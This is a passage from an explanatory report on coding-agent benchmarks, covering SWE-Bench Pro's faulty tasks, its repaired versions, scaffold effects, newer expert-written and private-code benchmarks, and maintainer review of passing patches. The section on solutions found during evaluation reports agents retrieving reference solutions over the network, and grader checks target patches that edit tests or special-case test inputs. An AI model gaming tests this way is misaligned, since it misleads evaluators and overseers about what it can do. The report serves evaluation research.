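| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Tasks are private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 start-ups' private code | Only results are public |

The open-source projects use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training proprietary models on the code. But a licence doesn't keep code off the web, and there are signs that the deterrent failed. Anthropic's screens flagged some SWE-Bench Pro tasks for memorisation, as described earlier. Ganhotra points out that in April 2026 OpenAI also attached a note about memorisation to GPT-5.5's score on the public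 set.

Private code offers better protection against contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page reports that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set, which uses start-ups' private code. GPT-5 scored 23.1% and 14.9%. With only 276 commercial tasks, chance could explain the first drop but probably not the second. Neither drop measures contamination, because the start-ups' code may also be harder to work with.

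Scale AI keeps the held-out set to check for overfitting and doesn't plan to publish its results on the public leaderboards. A gap between the public and held-out scores could show that developers had trained on the public tasks. The gap would be less useful for detecting memorised fixes, because the held-out projects are on the web too.

### From 23.3% to 80.3%

The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). The Decoder attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5.

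Looser limits account for part of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, with at most 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, it scored 25.9% under those limits and 41.8% in the main results, for which Scale Labs allowed 250 turns and set no cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. The best score in the 2025 paper was 43.6%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise from that score to 80.3% is about 37 points instead of 57.

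Later scores also vary by source. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard in October 2026 was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. Morph, a software vendor, lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, a figure Anthropic reported. Morph attributes the gap to scaffolds and to differences between the sets. A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that Scale Labs hasn't listed several of the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 got similar scores from Scale Labs (51.9%) and Anthropic (53.4%).

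### OpenAI's audit

In its July audit of the public set, OpenAI first used an automatic filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly faulty, and two groups then reviewed them.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could explore the repository and run tests, which helped them separate real omissions from details a programmer could learn from nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the set). In the second review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed their own views before seeing the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

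The faults fall into four types. Three were also found in SWE-bench Verified: overly strict tests, underspecified tasks and low-coverage tests. The fourth is a misleading prompt, which points the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose these as the main fault in 9.4% of all public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This audit, like the February one, could easily miss such tests. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share of faulty tasks could be above 34%.

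OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, instead of benchmarks that reuse tests written for one change to a project.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. OpenAI doesn't state this limit, and Claude Fable 5 had already scored above 70%.

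One reason is that low-coverage tests make a task easier. Excluding tasks whose main fault is low coverage leaves about 180 of the engineers' 249 broken tasks, or 170 of the agent review's 200. If none of those could be passed, the highest possible score would be between 75% and 77%.

A smaller audit suggests a similar ceiling. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, drew 30 tasks at random and had ten model configurations attempt each one three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong. At that rejection rate, an agent that solved every task would score 76%. The close match may be partly luck, since the sample was small and the judge was a language model.

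A score of 80.3% means that Claude Fable 5 passed 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks whose faults can make correct solutions fail. The possible explanations are the same as for scores above the ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, including retrieval at test time.

### Solutions found during the evaluation

Scale AI and Reflection AI studied this problem while preparing a repaired version of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They found that agents with network access sometimes retrieved the reference solution. One unnamed frontier model had copied the solution in 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked access, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

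The other 114 tasks make up 15.6% of the public set, so retrieval may have raised that model's score by almost 16 points. The model could solve the remaining two-thirds of the cases without the copy, so counting copied solutions would exaggerate the effect on the score, just as counting memorised fixes would.

Agents don't always repeat a success, so some of the 114 failures could be due to chance. A separate repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, helps estimate how many. When its makers blocked retrieval for one model, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so blocking retrieval probably caused most of the 186 new failures.

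The amount of retrieval varies between evaluations. In a later test with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. None of these figures measures how much retrieval contributed to developers' published scores, since developers may have restricted access in their own ways.

In V2, agents can connect only to the model while they work. The grader then applies the submitted patch to a fresh copy of the project, so nothing else the agent changed can affect the result.

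### Repairing the tasks

The V2 team reviewed the 731 public tasks in several rounds, the last of which had two audits. In the first, a language-model agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch. In the second, the team ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two scaffolds, and a language model judged whether the tested model or the task was at fault for each failure. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks. The second caught 39 that the first had missed, because some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it.

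Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags. Their rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the gold patch implements it. The engineers corrected faulty instructions, but the team usually discarded tasks with faulty tests, since rewriting tests to suit the instructions would change what the benchmark measures.

To check an edit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is much better evidence that a task is fair than the original merged fix passing, but one success doesn't prove that the tests accept every correct solution, and it can't show whether they are too lenient.

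The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. The table counts each of these 480 tasks once, by its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are insufficient | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
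| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the public set, more than twice OpenAI's estimate of 30%. But about half of them had a problem with the grading program or environment, and many of the repairs to these tasks only stopped the grader from running unrelated tests. Without that group and the "other" group, 212 tasks remain, or 29% of the public set. The two estimates of how many tasks had faulty instructions or tests are therefore fairly close, though they may not count the same tasks.

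One of the discarded tasks is to add a new cache to flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything would pass.

### Why repair raised scores

Vuls is a program that scans computers for known security weaknesses. One task is to make it list the applications installed on a Mac. In the hidden test, vuls can't read an application's name, but the application is in a folder called `Sample.app`. To pass, vuls must give the name as `Sample`, because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending.

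The original instructions didn't mention this and told agents to preserve names exactly as returned, apart from surrounding spaces. Some agents used the folder's full name, `Sample.app`, and failed. The repaired instructions tell agents to use the folder's name without `.app`, and the test is unchanged. No configuration had solved the original task, but all five systems the team compared solved the repaired one.

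The new instructions make the task easier, but the old version didn't measure a useful skill. A competent engineer had no way to know to drop the ending from the name, and the old instructions suggested keeping it.

Some other scores rose without any change in the agents' work. Another flipt task requires a change to the program's settings, and a correct patch also updates a sample settings file. The hidden tests edit the same file, and the old grader couldn't apply them on top of the agent's edit, so it failed the patch. Such conflicts caused 44 failures for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 on the original benchmark. The new grader restores the file first, and neither model fails a V2 task for this reason.

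The table shows six of the 11 systems that the V2 team tested.

| Model (scaffold) | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Claude Code) | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 (mini-swe-agent) | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (mini-swe-agent) | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (mini-swe-agent) | 87.2% | 52.9% |

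Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks, and every task was solved by at least one frontier model. V2 is therefore saturated for the best models, and the team warns that small differences between their scores don't reflect differences in ability. V2 scores can't be compared with earlier SWE-Bench Pro scores, because the tasks, instructions, grader and network access all changed.

The hard tasks are the 51 left after experts removed three of the 54 that at least two of five model families had failed. They separate weaker models from the leaders much better than the full set does. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra were practically tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard tasks and Gemini only 30. The leaders are still too close to rank, since Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 differ by three tasks.

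The choice of models for the audit may also have favored Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in the results. The team looked for unfair failures by these two models, so it was more likely to repair flaws that affected them than flaws that affected only other models. The review of every task's instructions and the blind checks limit this advantage but may not remove it.

### A second repair

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which appeared in September 2026, made fewer changes than V2. According to the V2 team's comparison, it refined 102 tasks that public reports and outside audits, including OpenAI's, had identified, while the V2 team audited all 731. It also blocked a list of websites, whereas V2 blocks all network access except the connection to the model.

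The most important difference is how the two teams checked their edits. SWE-Bench Pro Verified tested its edits by having models attempt the tasks. This is faster than hiring a second engineer, as the V2 team did, but a model may pass because it remembers the fix, even if the instructions still omit something. An engineer who has never seen the fix tests the instructions better. The V2 team had an interest in presenting its own method favourably, but the advantage of using such an engineer doesn't depend on the team's account of the other benchmark.

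### How much the scaffold matters

The V2 team also ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds to see how much the scaffold affects the score. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
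| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The team then divided the variance in individual pass-or-fail results by source. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for another 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task that none of these factors explained.

A factor can account for a small share of this variance and still affect scores a lot. Suppose two models pass 98% and 90% of the same tasks. The average pass rate is 94%, so the variance of a single result is 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564. Each model is four points from the average, so the variance between the models is 0.04² = 0.0016. That is only 2.8% of the total, even though one model fails five times as many tasks as the other.

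Leaving out the variance due to tasks and unexplained variation is more useful for choosing a model or a scaffold. The model then accounts for about 80% of what remains, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing for 11%. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, found a similar division in a different set of results, 35 runs on SWE-bench Verified in which models and scaffolds overlapped. There, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in agents' ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. The agreement is only rough, because Bulut measured ability on another scale and the scaffold's share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

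The V2 experiment probably understates how much scaffolds can affect scores. It covered only three models and three scaffolds, with one counted attempt per task, and two of the models scored too close to the ceiling for a better scaffold to help much. Even so, Inkling scored 7.5 points higher with OpenCode than with Pi.

Other comparisons show larger gaps. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ranged over 29.8 points across nine scaffolds. The submissions were not controlled experiments, and teams may have put in different amounts of effort. Three submissions that one team made on different dates, with the same model and nominally the same scaffold, solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

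*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports an even wider gap between scaffolds on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 82.1% in OpenCode. A scaffold that suits one model can lower another's score, so testing every model in the same scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

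Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement. With the scaffolds that current leaderboards cover, even an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than 0.10. Testing more scaffolds would often raise it more.

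Scaffolds can also change how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model uses, even when they barely affect accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

### Maintenance and audit trails

OpenAI abandoned both benchmarks because of their faults. Nadgir and colleagues argue that researchers should instead maintain saturated benchmarks, partly because some faults appear only when agents are good enough to run into them. Among CORE-Bench's 45 hardest tasks, they found 15 with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts. Earlier agents had been too weak to expose most of these faults.

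The V2 team makes a similar case. V2 can still distinguish between the cheaper, weaker models that many people use. When every task is solvable and the grades are reliable, the benchmark can also compare costs or show that a new version of an agent has broken something. But V2's tasks are still public and predate the models tested on them, so a score of 99% is weak evidence of how a model would handle unfamiliar work. The new tasks OpenAI calls for would address that problem better than repairing old ones.

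The V2 team also draws practical lessons for people who maintain benchmarks:

- Use strong agents to look for faults, and have people check what they find.
- Repair the instructions and leave the tests alone, then have someone solve the task from the new text.
- Grade patches in a clean environment.
- Number each version of the benchmark and publish the grade for every task.
- Check that common scaffolds run on every task. Two of the three in the V2 experiment wouldn't install on some tasks until the team fixed the environments.

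Publishing grades for each task would also help provide the audit trail that Ganhotra proposed in November 2026. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody else can calculate a score on the sound tasks alone. If the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken are the right ones to exclude, Claude Fable 5 could have solved anywhere from 338 to all 482 of the remaining tasks (70% to 100%).

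Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its internal test Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. A company could keep such tasks secret to prevent contamination and still publish how many it reviewed, what faults it found and how many it removed.

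## New tasks: recent, private or written by experts

SWE-Bench Pro V2 has better instructions and a better grader than the original, but its fixes are still on the web, where models can learn them. Other benchmark makers have tried to find tasks whose answers aren't in any training data. They use three main approaches:

| Approach | What the model shouldn't have seen | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recent tasks | Fixes made after its release | Little human screening; each batch soon gets old |
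| Expert-written tasks | The requested change, which nobody has published | Skilled labour; the project itself may be familiar |
| Private company code | The change and the whole project | Few tasks; outsiders can't check them |

### Tasks newer than the model

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, automated the construction of SWE-bench-style tasks so that new ones could keep arriving. Their system works in four steps:

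1. **Collect.** It started with about 450,000 pull requests from over 30,000 Python repositories. It kept about 153,400 that resolved a single issue and changed both code and tests.
2. **Build an environment.** A language model reads files such as the README, writes up to three sets of installation instructions, and revises them if they produce errors. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories.
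3. **Run the tests.** At least one must fail on the old code, and all must pass with the merged fix.
4. **Rate the task.** A model trained on the human ratings from OpenAI's 2024 review labels each task's clarity, difficulty and test quality.

This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The automatic ratings are a poor substitute for human screening. On 413 validation examples per label, the model was right about test quality 67% of the time and about clarity 79% of the time. About 80% of the clarity examples had the same label, so always guessing that label would have been about as accurate.

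The SWE-rebench team runs each model on its leaderboard five times and marks in red any result that includes tasks dated before the model's release. The release date is a cautious cutoff, because training ends before a model comes out. An agent could still look up the solution to a newer task during the test, so the team also turns off web search in Claude Code and Codex.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called RepoLaunch that builds environments by installing projects through trial and error. A second agent runs the tests to check the result. Old code often fails to install because the packages it depends on have changed, so RepoLaunch uses a server that offers only package versions from before the task's date. The benchmark's first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories. By June 2025, it had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories (SWE-bench-Live,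 2025).

That first release covers issues from January 2024 to April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, came out in February 2025, so most of the tasks were older than the model. A regularly updated benchmark protects against contamination only if testers use the tasks newer than each model.

### What the leaderboard can show

The February 2026 batch of SWE-rebench (2026) has 57 tasks from 46 repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%, and GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 with 62.8% each. The site lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but this covers only variation between runs. With 57 tasks, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about six points, so the gaps between these four models are weak evidence of which is better.

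Scores also change from one batch to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on January's 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar (2026), 13.6 points lower than in February. Chance could explain a difference of that size between two small batches. Between the two batches, the team also removed the 80-step limit and, for some tasks, began telling agents the names of functions that the hidden tests call.

The team has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) describes a batch of 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. In a later comparison, TheWinCentral reports that GPT-5.5 solved more SWE-rebench tasks than Claude Opus 4.8.

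### Why scores on newer tasks are lower

Models usually do worse on these benchmarks than on SWE-bench Verified. With the same scaffold and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. A March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. The SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench papers both suggest that contamination or overfitting may have inflated the SWE-bench Verified scores.

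Human screening could account for much of the difference. OpenAI's reviewers discarded about two-thirds of the tasks they examined for SWE-bench Verified, but nobody reviewed the new tasks in the same way. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone. Screening alone can produce a difference this large. GPT-4o's score on the original SWE-bench was also about half its score on SWE-bench Verified, although the tasks come from the same projects and years.

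The new tasks are also larger. The average gold patch in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines, compared with about 33 in the original SWE-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines or at least three files.

Harder tasks lower some models' scores more than others'. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, has stricter grading than version 1.1 and reference solutions with 89% more changed lines. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. A larger drop on new tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that a model had memorised the old ones.

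Comparisons within a benchmark are more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate stayed fairly stable across issues from early 2024 to early 2025. If the model had memorised many of the fixes, it should have done better on the older issues, unless those were harder. It solved 23.0% of the tasks from projects that are also in SWE-bench and 18.9% of those from other projects, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

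Differences in difficulty also complicated Chen and colleagues' test of SchrodingerRepo on newer tasks. Date-stamped batches of tasks allow a better test for contamination. If models released after a batch improve more on it than on an equally difficult batch that none of them could have seen, contamination is a likely cause.

### Tasks written by experts

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses new tasks written by engineers so that the fixes are not already public. The benchmark comes from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance specialists. Seventeen engineers wrote the 100 tasks, which cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages.

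Each engineer chose a project they knew well and wrote a ticket, a short request for a change. They couldn't use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, and they couldn't get an AI's help with the idea or solution. The median ticket is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Agents work offline and can't see the project's later history. The team also compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates.

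The author of each task also writes its grader, which awards partial credit. Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. If *cᵢ* is the score on that criterion, from 0 to 1, the total is

score = Σ *wᵢcᵢ*.

Two kinds of rule can reduce this total. A blocker is an essential criterion, and failing it caps the score at a level such as 0.60. A gate is a condition such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, and failing it makes the score 0. Here are four invented patches for a ticket about cancelling queued jobs:

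| Patch | Weighted total | Blocker | Gate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | Passed | Passed | 1.00 |
| Misses some unusual cases | 0.80 | Passed | Passed | 0.80 |
| Sometimes deletes the wrong job | 0.80 | Failed | Passed | 0.60 |
| Complete, but edits the project's tests | 1.00 | Passed | Failed | 0 |

Pass-or-fail grading would give the last three patches the same score. Programs check most of the criteria, and language-model judgements account for only 0.85% of the total weight.

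### Checking the graders

Before accepting a task, the system runs its grader on three patches. The reference solution must score 1, and both the untouched code and a patch that adds only a comment must score 0. Many tasks have further checks:

- In 35 tasks, the grader must accept a different correct solution.
- In 30 tasks, it must reject a patch that cheats, for example by handling only the inputs in the tests.
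- In 42 tasks, it must give a low score to a lazy or empty patch.

These checks look for both false fails and false passes, while most benchmarks built from merged fixes don't check for both. But 65 tasks have no alternative solution, so the only patch known to earn full marks on them is the author's own. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge review a sample of grades, but until then the error rates are unknown.

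Because every criterion must fail on the untouched code, an author can't award points just for keeping existing functions working. A check that they still work has to be a gate or part of another criterion, and only 14 tasks have gates.

### Results for seven models

Each model attempted every task five times. The margins in the table are 95% intervals that reflect the choice of tasks.

| Model | Score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit every time | Median steps |
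|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% ± 4.7 | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% ± 5.5 | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% ± 3.7 | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 127 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% ± 4.3 | 3.8% | 9 | 1 | 166 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% ± 3.3 | 1.0% | 5 | 0 | 137 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% ± 3.7 | 3.0% | 9 | 0 | 160 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% ± 3.5 | 1.0% | 4 | 0 | 73 |

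(Gemini's results cover 99 tasks because it had no valid run on the other one.)

The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are effectively tied, since the paired interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra was more consistent and took about a fifth as many steps. The last three models are also tied.

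When a run reached the limit on steps or output, the team discarded it and repeated it. This happened to 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user would probably see such a run as a failure. If the 27 runs had counted as zeros, Claude Opus 5.5's average would have been about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra's. This is a low estimate, because those runs might have earned partial credit.

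All seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7% on the hardest task, adding a new output format to a compiler called CirC. The task may be very hard, but a faulty grader could also produce near-identical low scores. Because of this risk, the team told task authors to investigate any task on which a test model always scored zero.

### Why 63.7% and 96.9% aren't comparable

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose fixes are public, and 63.7% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, whose fixes aren't. Factors other than memorised fixes explain the 33-point gap.

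Scores on the two benchmarks measure different things, because SWE-Bench Pro V2 gives no partial credit. The closest equivalent on ExpertCrowd-SWE is the share of runs with full credit, which was 23.4% for GPT-6 Astra. By that measure, the gap between the model's scores on the two benchmarks is 73.5 points.

ExpertCrowd-SWE also selected its final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models. Suppose an agent solves 240 of 300 candidate tasks, or 80%. If the benchmark keeps the 60 tasks it failed and 40 that it solved, its score drops to 40%, although its ability hasn't changed and memory plays no part. V2, by contrast, repaired or discarded tasks that strong agents failed unfairly.

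Scores can differ just as much between two benchmarks that both avoid public fixes. DeepSWE, like ExpertCrowd-SWE, consists of original tasks whose solutions no project has merged. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored at least 71.4% on DeepSWE and 32.5% on ExpertCrowd-SWE, a gap of at least 38.9 points. The differences in tasks, scaffolds and grading between the two benchmarks are enough to produce a larger gap than GPT-6 Astra's 33 points.

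Even if tasks with and without public fixes were equally difficult and graded in the same way, comparing them would show only the effect of training on the fixes, not of training on the surrounding code. That code may also be in the models' training data, because the projects in ExpertCrowd-SWE are public.

### Private company code

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on companies' unpublished code. Specific Labs licenses the code from them, so it has a commercial interest in showing that tasks based on such code test agents better than public or invented tasks do.

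One task is to make a billing service charge the correct tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, others use an outside tax service, and others collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent must work out from the code and connected services how to handle each case.

Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted ten tasks eight times, for a total of 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code scored 38.8%, GPT-6 Astra in Codex 33.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%.

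The 640 runs make the benchmark look larger than it is. Each score comes from 80 runs, but those runs cover only ten tasks. If an agent understands the tax rules, it may pass that task all eight times, and the extra passes reveal little about how it would do on other work. Let *T* be the number of tasks and *R* the number of runs per task. Let *B* be the variance between tasks in the agent's pass rate, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same task. The variance of the score is then

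*B*/*T* + *W*/(*TR*).

More runs shrink only the second term. If an agent always passed some tasks and always failed the others, *W* would be zero, and a score of 38.8% would have a standard error of 15.4 points however many times the agent repeated the ten tasks. With 80 separate tasks, the standard error would be 5.4 points. Real agents are less consistent, so the standard error for Real-SWE is probably between these two values.

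ExpertCrowd-SWE gives direct evidence that the choice of tasks matters more than variation between runs, since its intervals for the choice of tasks were two to ten times as wide. On Real-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by only four runs out of 80, so the ranking of the leaders is very uncertain.

### Secrecy and outside checking

When tasks are public, outsiders can find faults in them, as OpenAI and the V2 team did with SWE-Bench Pro, but developers can also train on them. Private tasks avoid that problem, but readers have to trust the people who made them. Specific Labs says that any behaviour its tests require must be stated or reasonably discoverable, but outsiders can't check this without access to the code.

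ExpertCrowd-SWE is a compromise, with 24 tasks released and 76 held back. Outsiders can inspect the released graders, but this gives limited assurance about the rest. Even if the 24 released tasks were a random sample with no faults, as many as ten of the 100 could plausibly be faulty. The split is more useful for detecting training on the public tasks. If new models start to improve faster on the 24 than on the 76, developers have probably trained on the released tasks or similar ones.

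Holding tasks back doesn't keep them completely secret either. To test a commercial model, testers must send the ticket and parts of the code to its developer's servers. They can keep the reference solution and grader private, but they have to rely on the developer not to train on the ticket and code.

Makers of private benchmarks could publish the audit trail that Ganhotra proposes. They could also release tasks after retiring them, so that outsiders could check old scores while newer tasks stay private.

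### Rebuilding a program

New tasks can also test work other than fixing bugs and adding features. In Yang, Lieret and colleagues' *ProgramBench* (2026), an agent gets a program that it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation, and must write a program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to SQLite, a database engine, and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.

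This design avoids some of the faults found in SWE-bench. If the documentation leaves something out, the agent can run the original program and see what it does. The tests compare behaviour, so the agent can choose its own function names and structure. *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports 248,853 hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program. On average, the tests run 79.7% of the original code's lines, so they could miss mistakes in how the agent reproduces the rest.

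ProgramBench doesn't avoid contamination, however, because the original programs are open source and models may have trained on their code. Yang and colleagues found that models tended to put everything in a single file, unlike the human authors. This suggests that the models didn't simply copy the originals, but they may still have memorized parts of them.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents short, informal requests. Snorkel AI contrasts these with SWE-Bench Pro's Open Library task, whose instructions run to 6,008 characters. Shorter requests leave more decisions to the agent, so fixed tests could reject good solutions. Snorkel AI therefore uses another agent to adapt the tests to each solution. The weakness of this method is that two solutions to the same task may face different tests. In July 2026, Snorkel AI reported that Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on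 62.1% of tasks.

### Questions, tests and refactoring

SWE Atlas, from Scale AI, has 284 tasks of three kinds, all written by experts:

- **Questions about code (124 tasks).** The agent investigates how a program works, often by running it, and writes an explanation.
- **Test writing (90 tasks).** The agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail when an empty stub replaces the part they are meant to test.
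- **Refactoring (70 tasks).** The agent reorganises code without changing its behaviour.

A language model also grades each answer against a checklist. Raghavendra and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 43.5% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 41.9%. Each solved only 29.2% of the tasks in all three attempts. Because the tasks are public, an outsider, Chaffee, was able to test another model on the questions, which scored 50.8%, and publish the full logs in *big-pickle-swe-atlas*.

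An agent must meet every required point on a question's checklist to pass, so it can fail many questions while meeting most of the points. One question is why an email service sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 reproduced the fault in a running copy of the program but failed because it hadn't also tested an address that matched no contact. The questions have 10.5 required points on average. An agent that met each point 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 42% of the questions, close to GPT-5.4's 40.8%.

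On refactoring, 60% to 80% of each model's work would have passed if only tests counted, but the models' actual scores in the same simple scaffold ranged from 10.0% to 38.6%. Agents often kept the program working but left duplicated code or old definitions in place. Three experts reviewed the checklists, and the team removed an item if at least two of them called it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Items that only one expert objected to could stay, so some of the failures may reflect differences in taste.

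## Maintainer review and real work: what a passing score predicts

People use benchmark scores to predict three things about real work: which of two models will do better, whether a new model improves on an old one, and what share of real tasks an agent can finish without help. A score can support one of these predictions and not another. For example, a benchmark that overstated every model's score by 30 points would still rank the models correctly, but it would overestimate the share of tasks they can finish.

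### Maintainers read the passing patches

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the last kind of prediction in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, published in March. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from Sphinx, a documentation tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and the study covers 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

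For the main analysis, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the hidden tests, and counted all the others as rejected. It deleted leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers then accepted the patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work. They couldn't run the tests, so METR told them the patches had passed, and asked them not to penalise a patch for lacking new tests. They knew people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

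Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a corrected rate of 50%.

After this correction, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rates on the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these two gaps follow from simple algebra:

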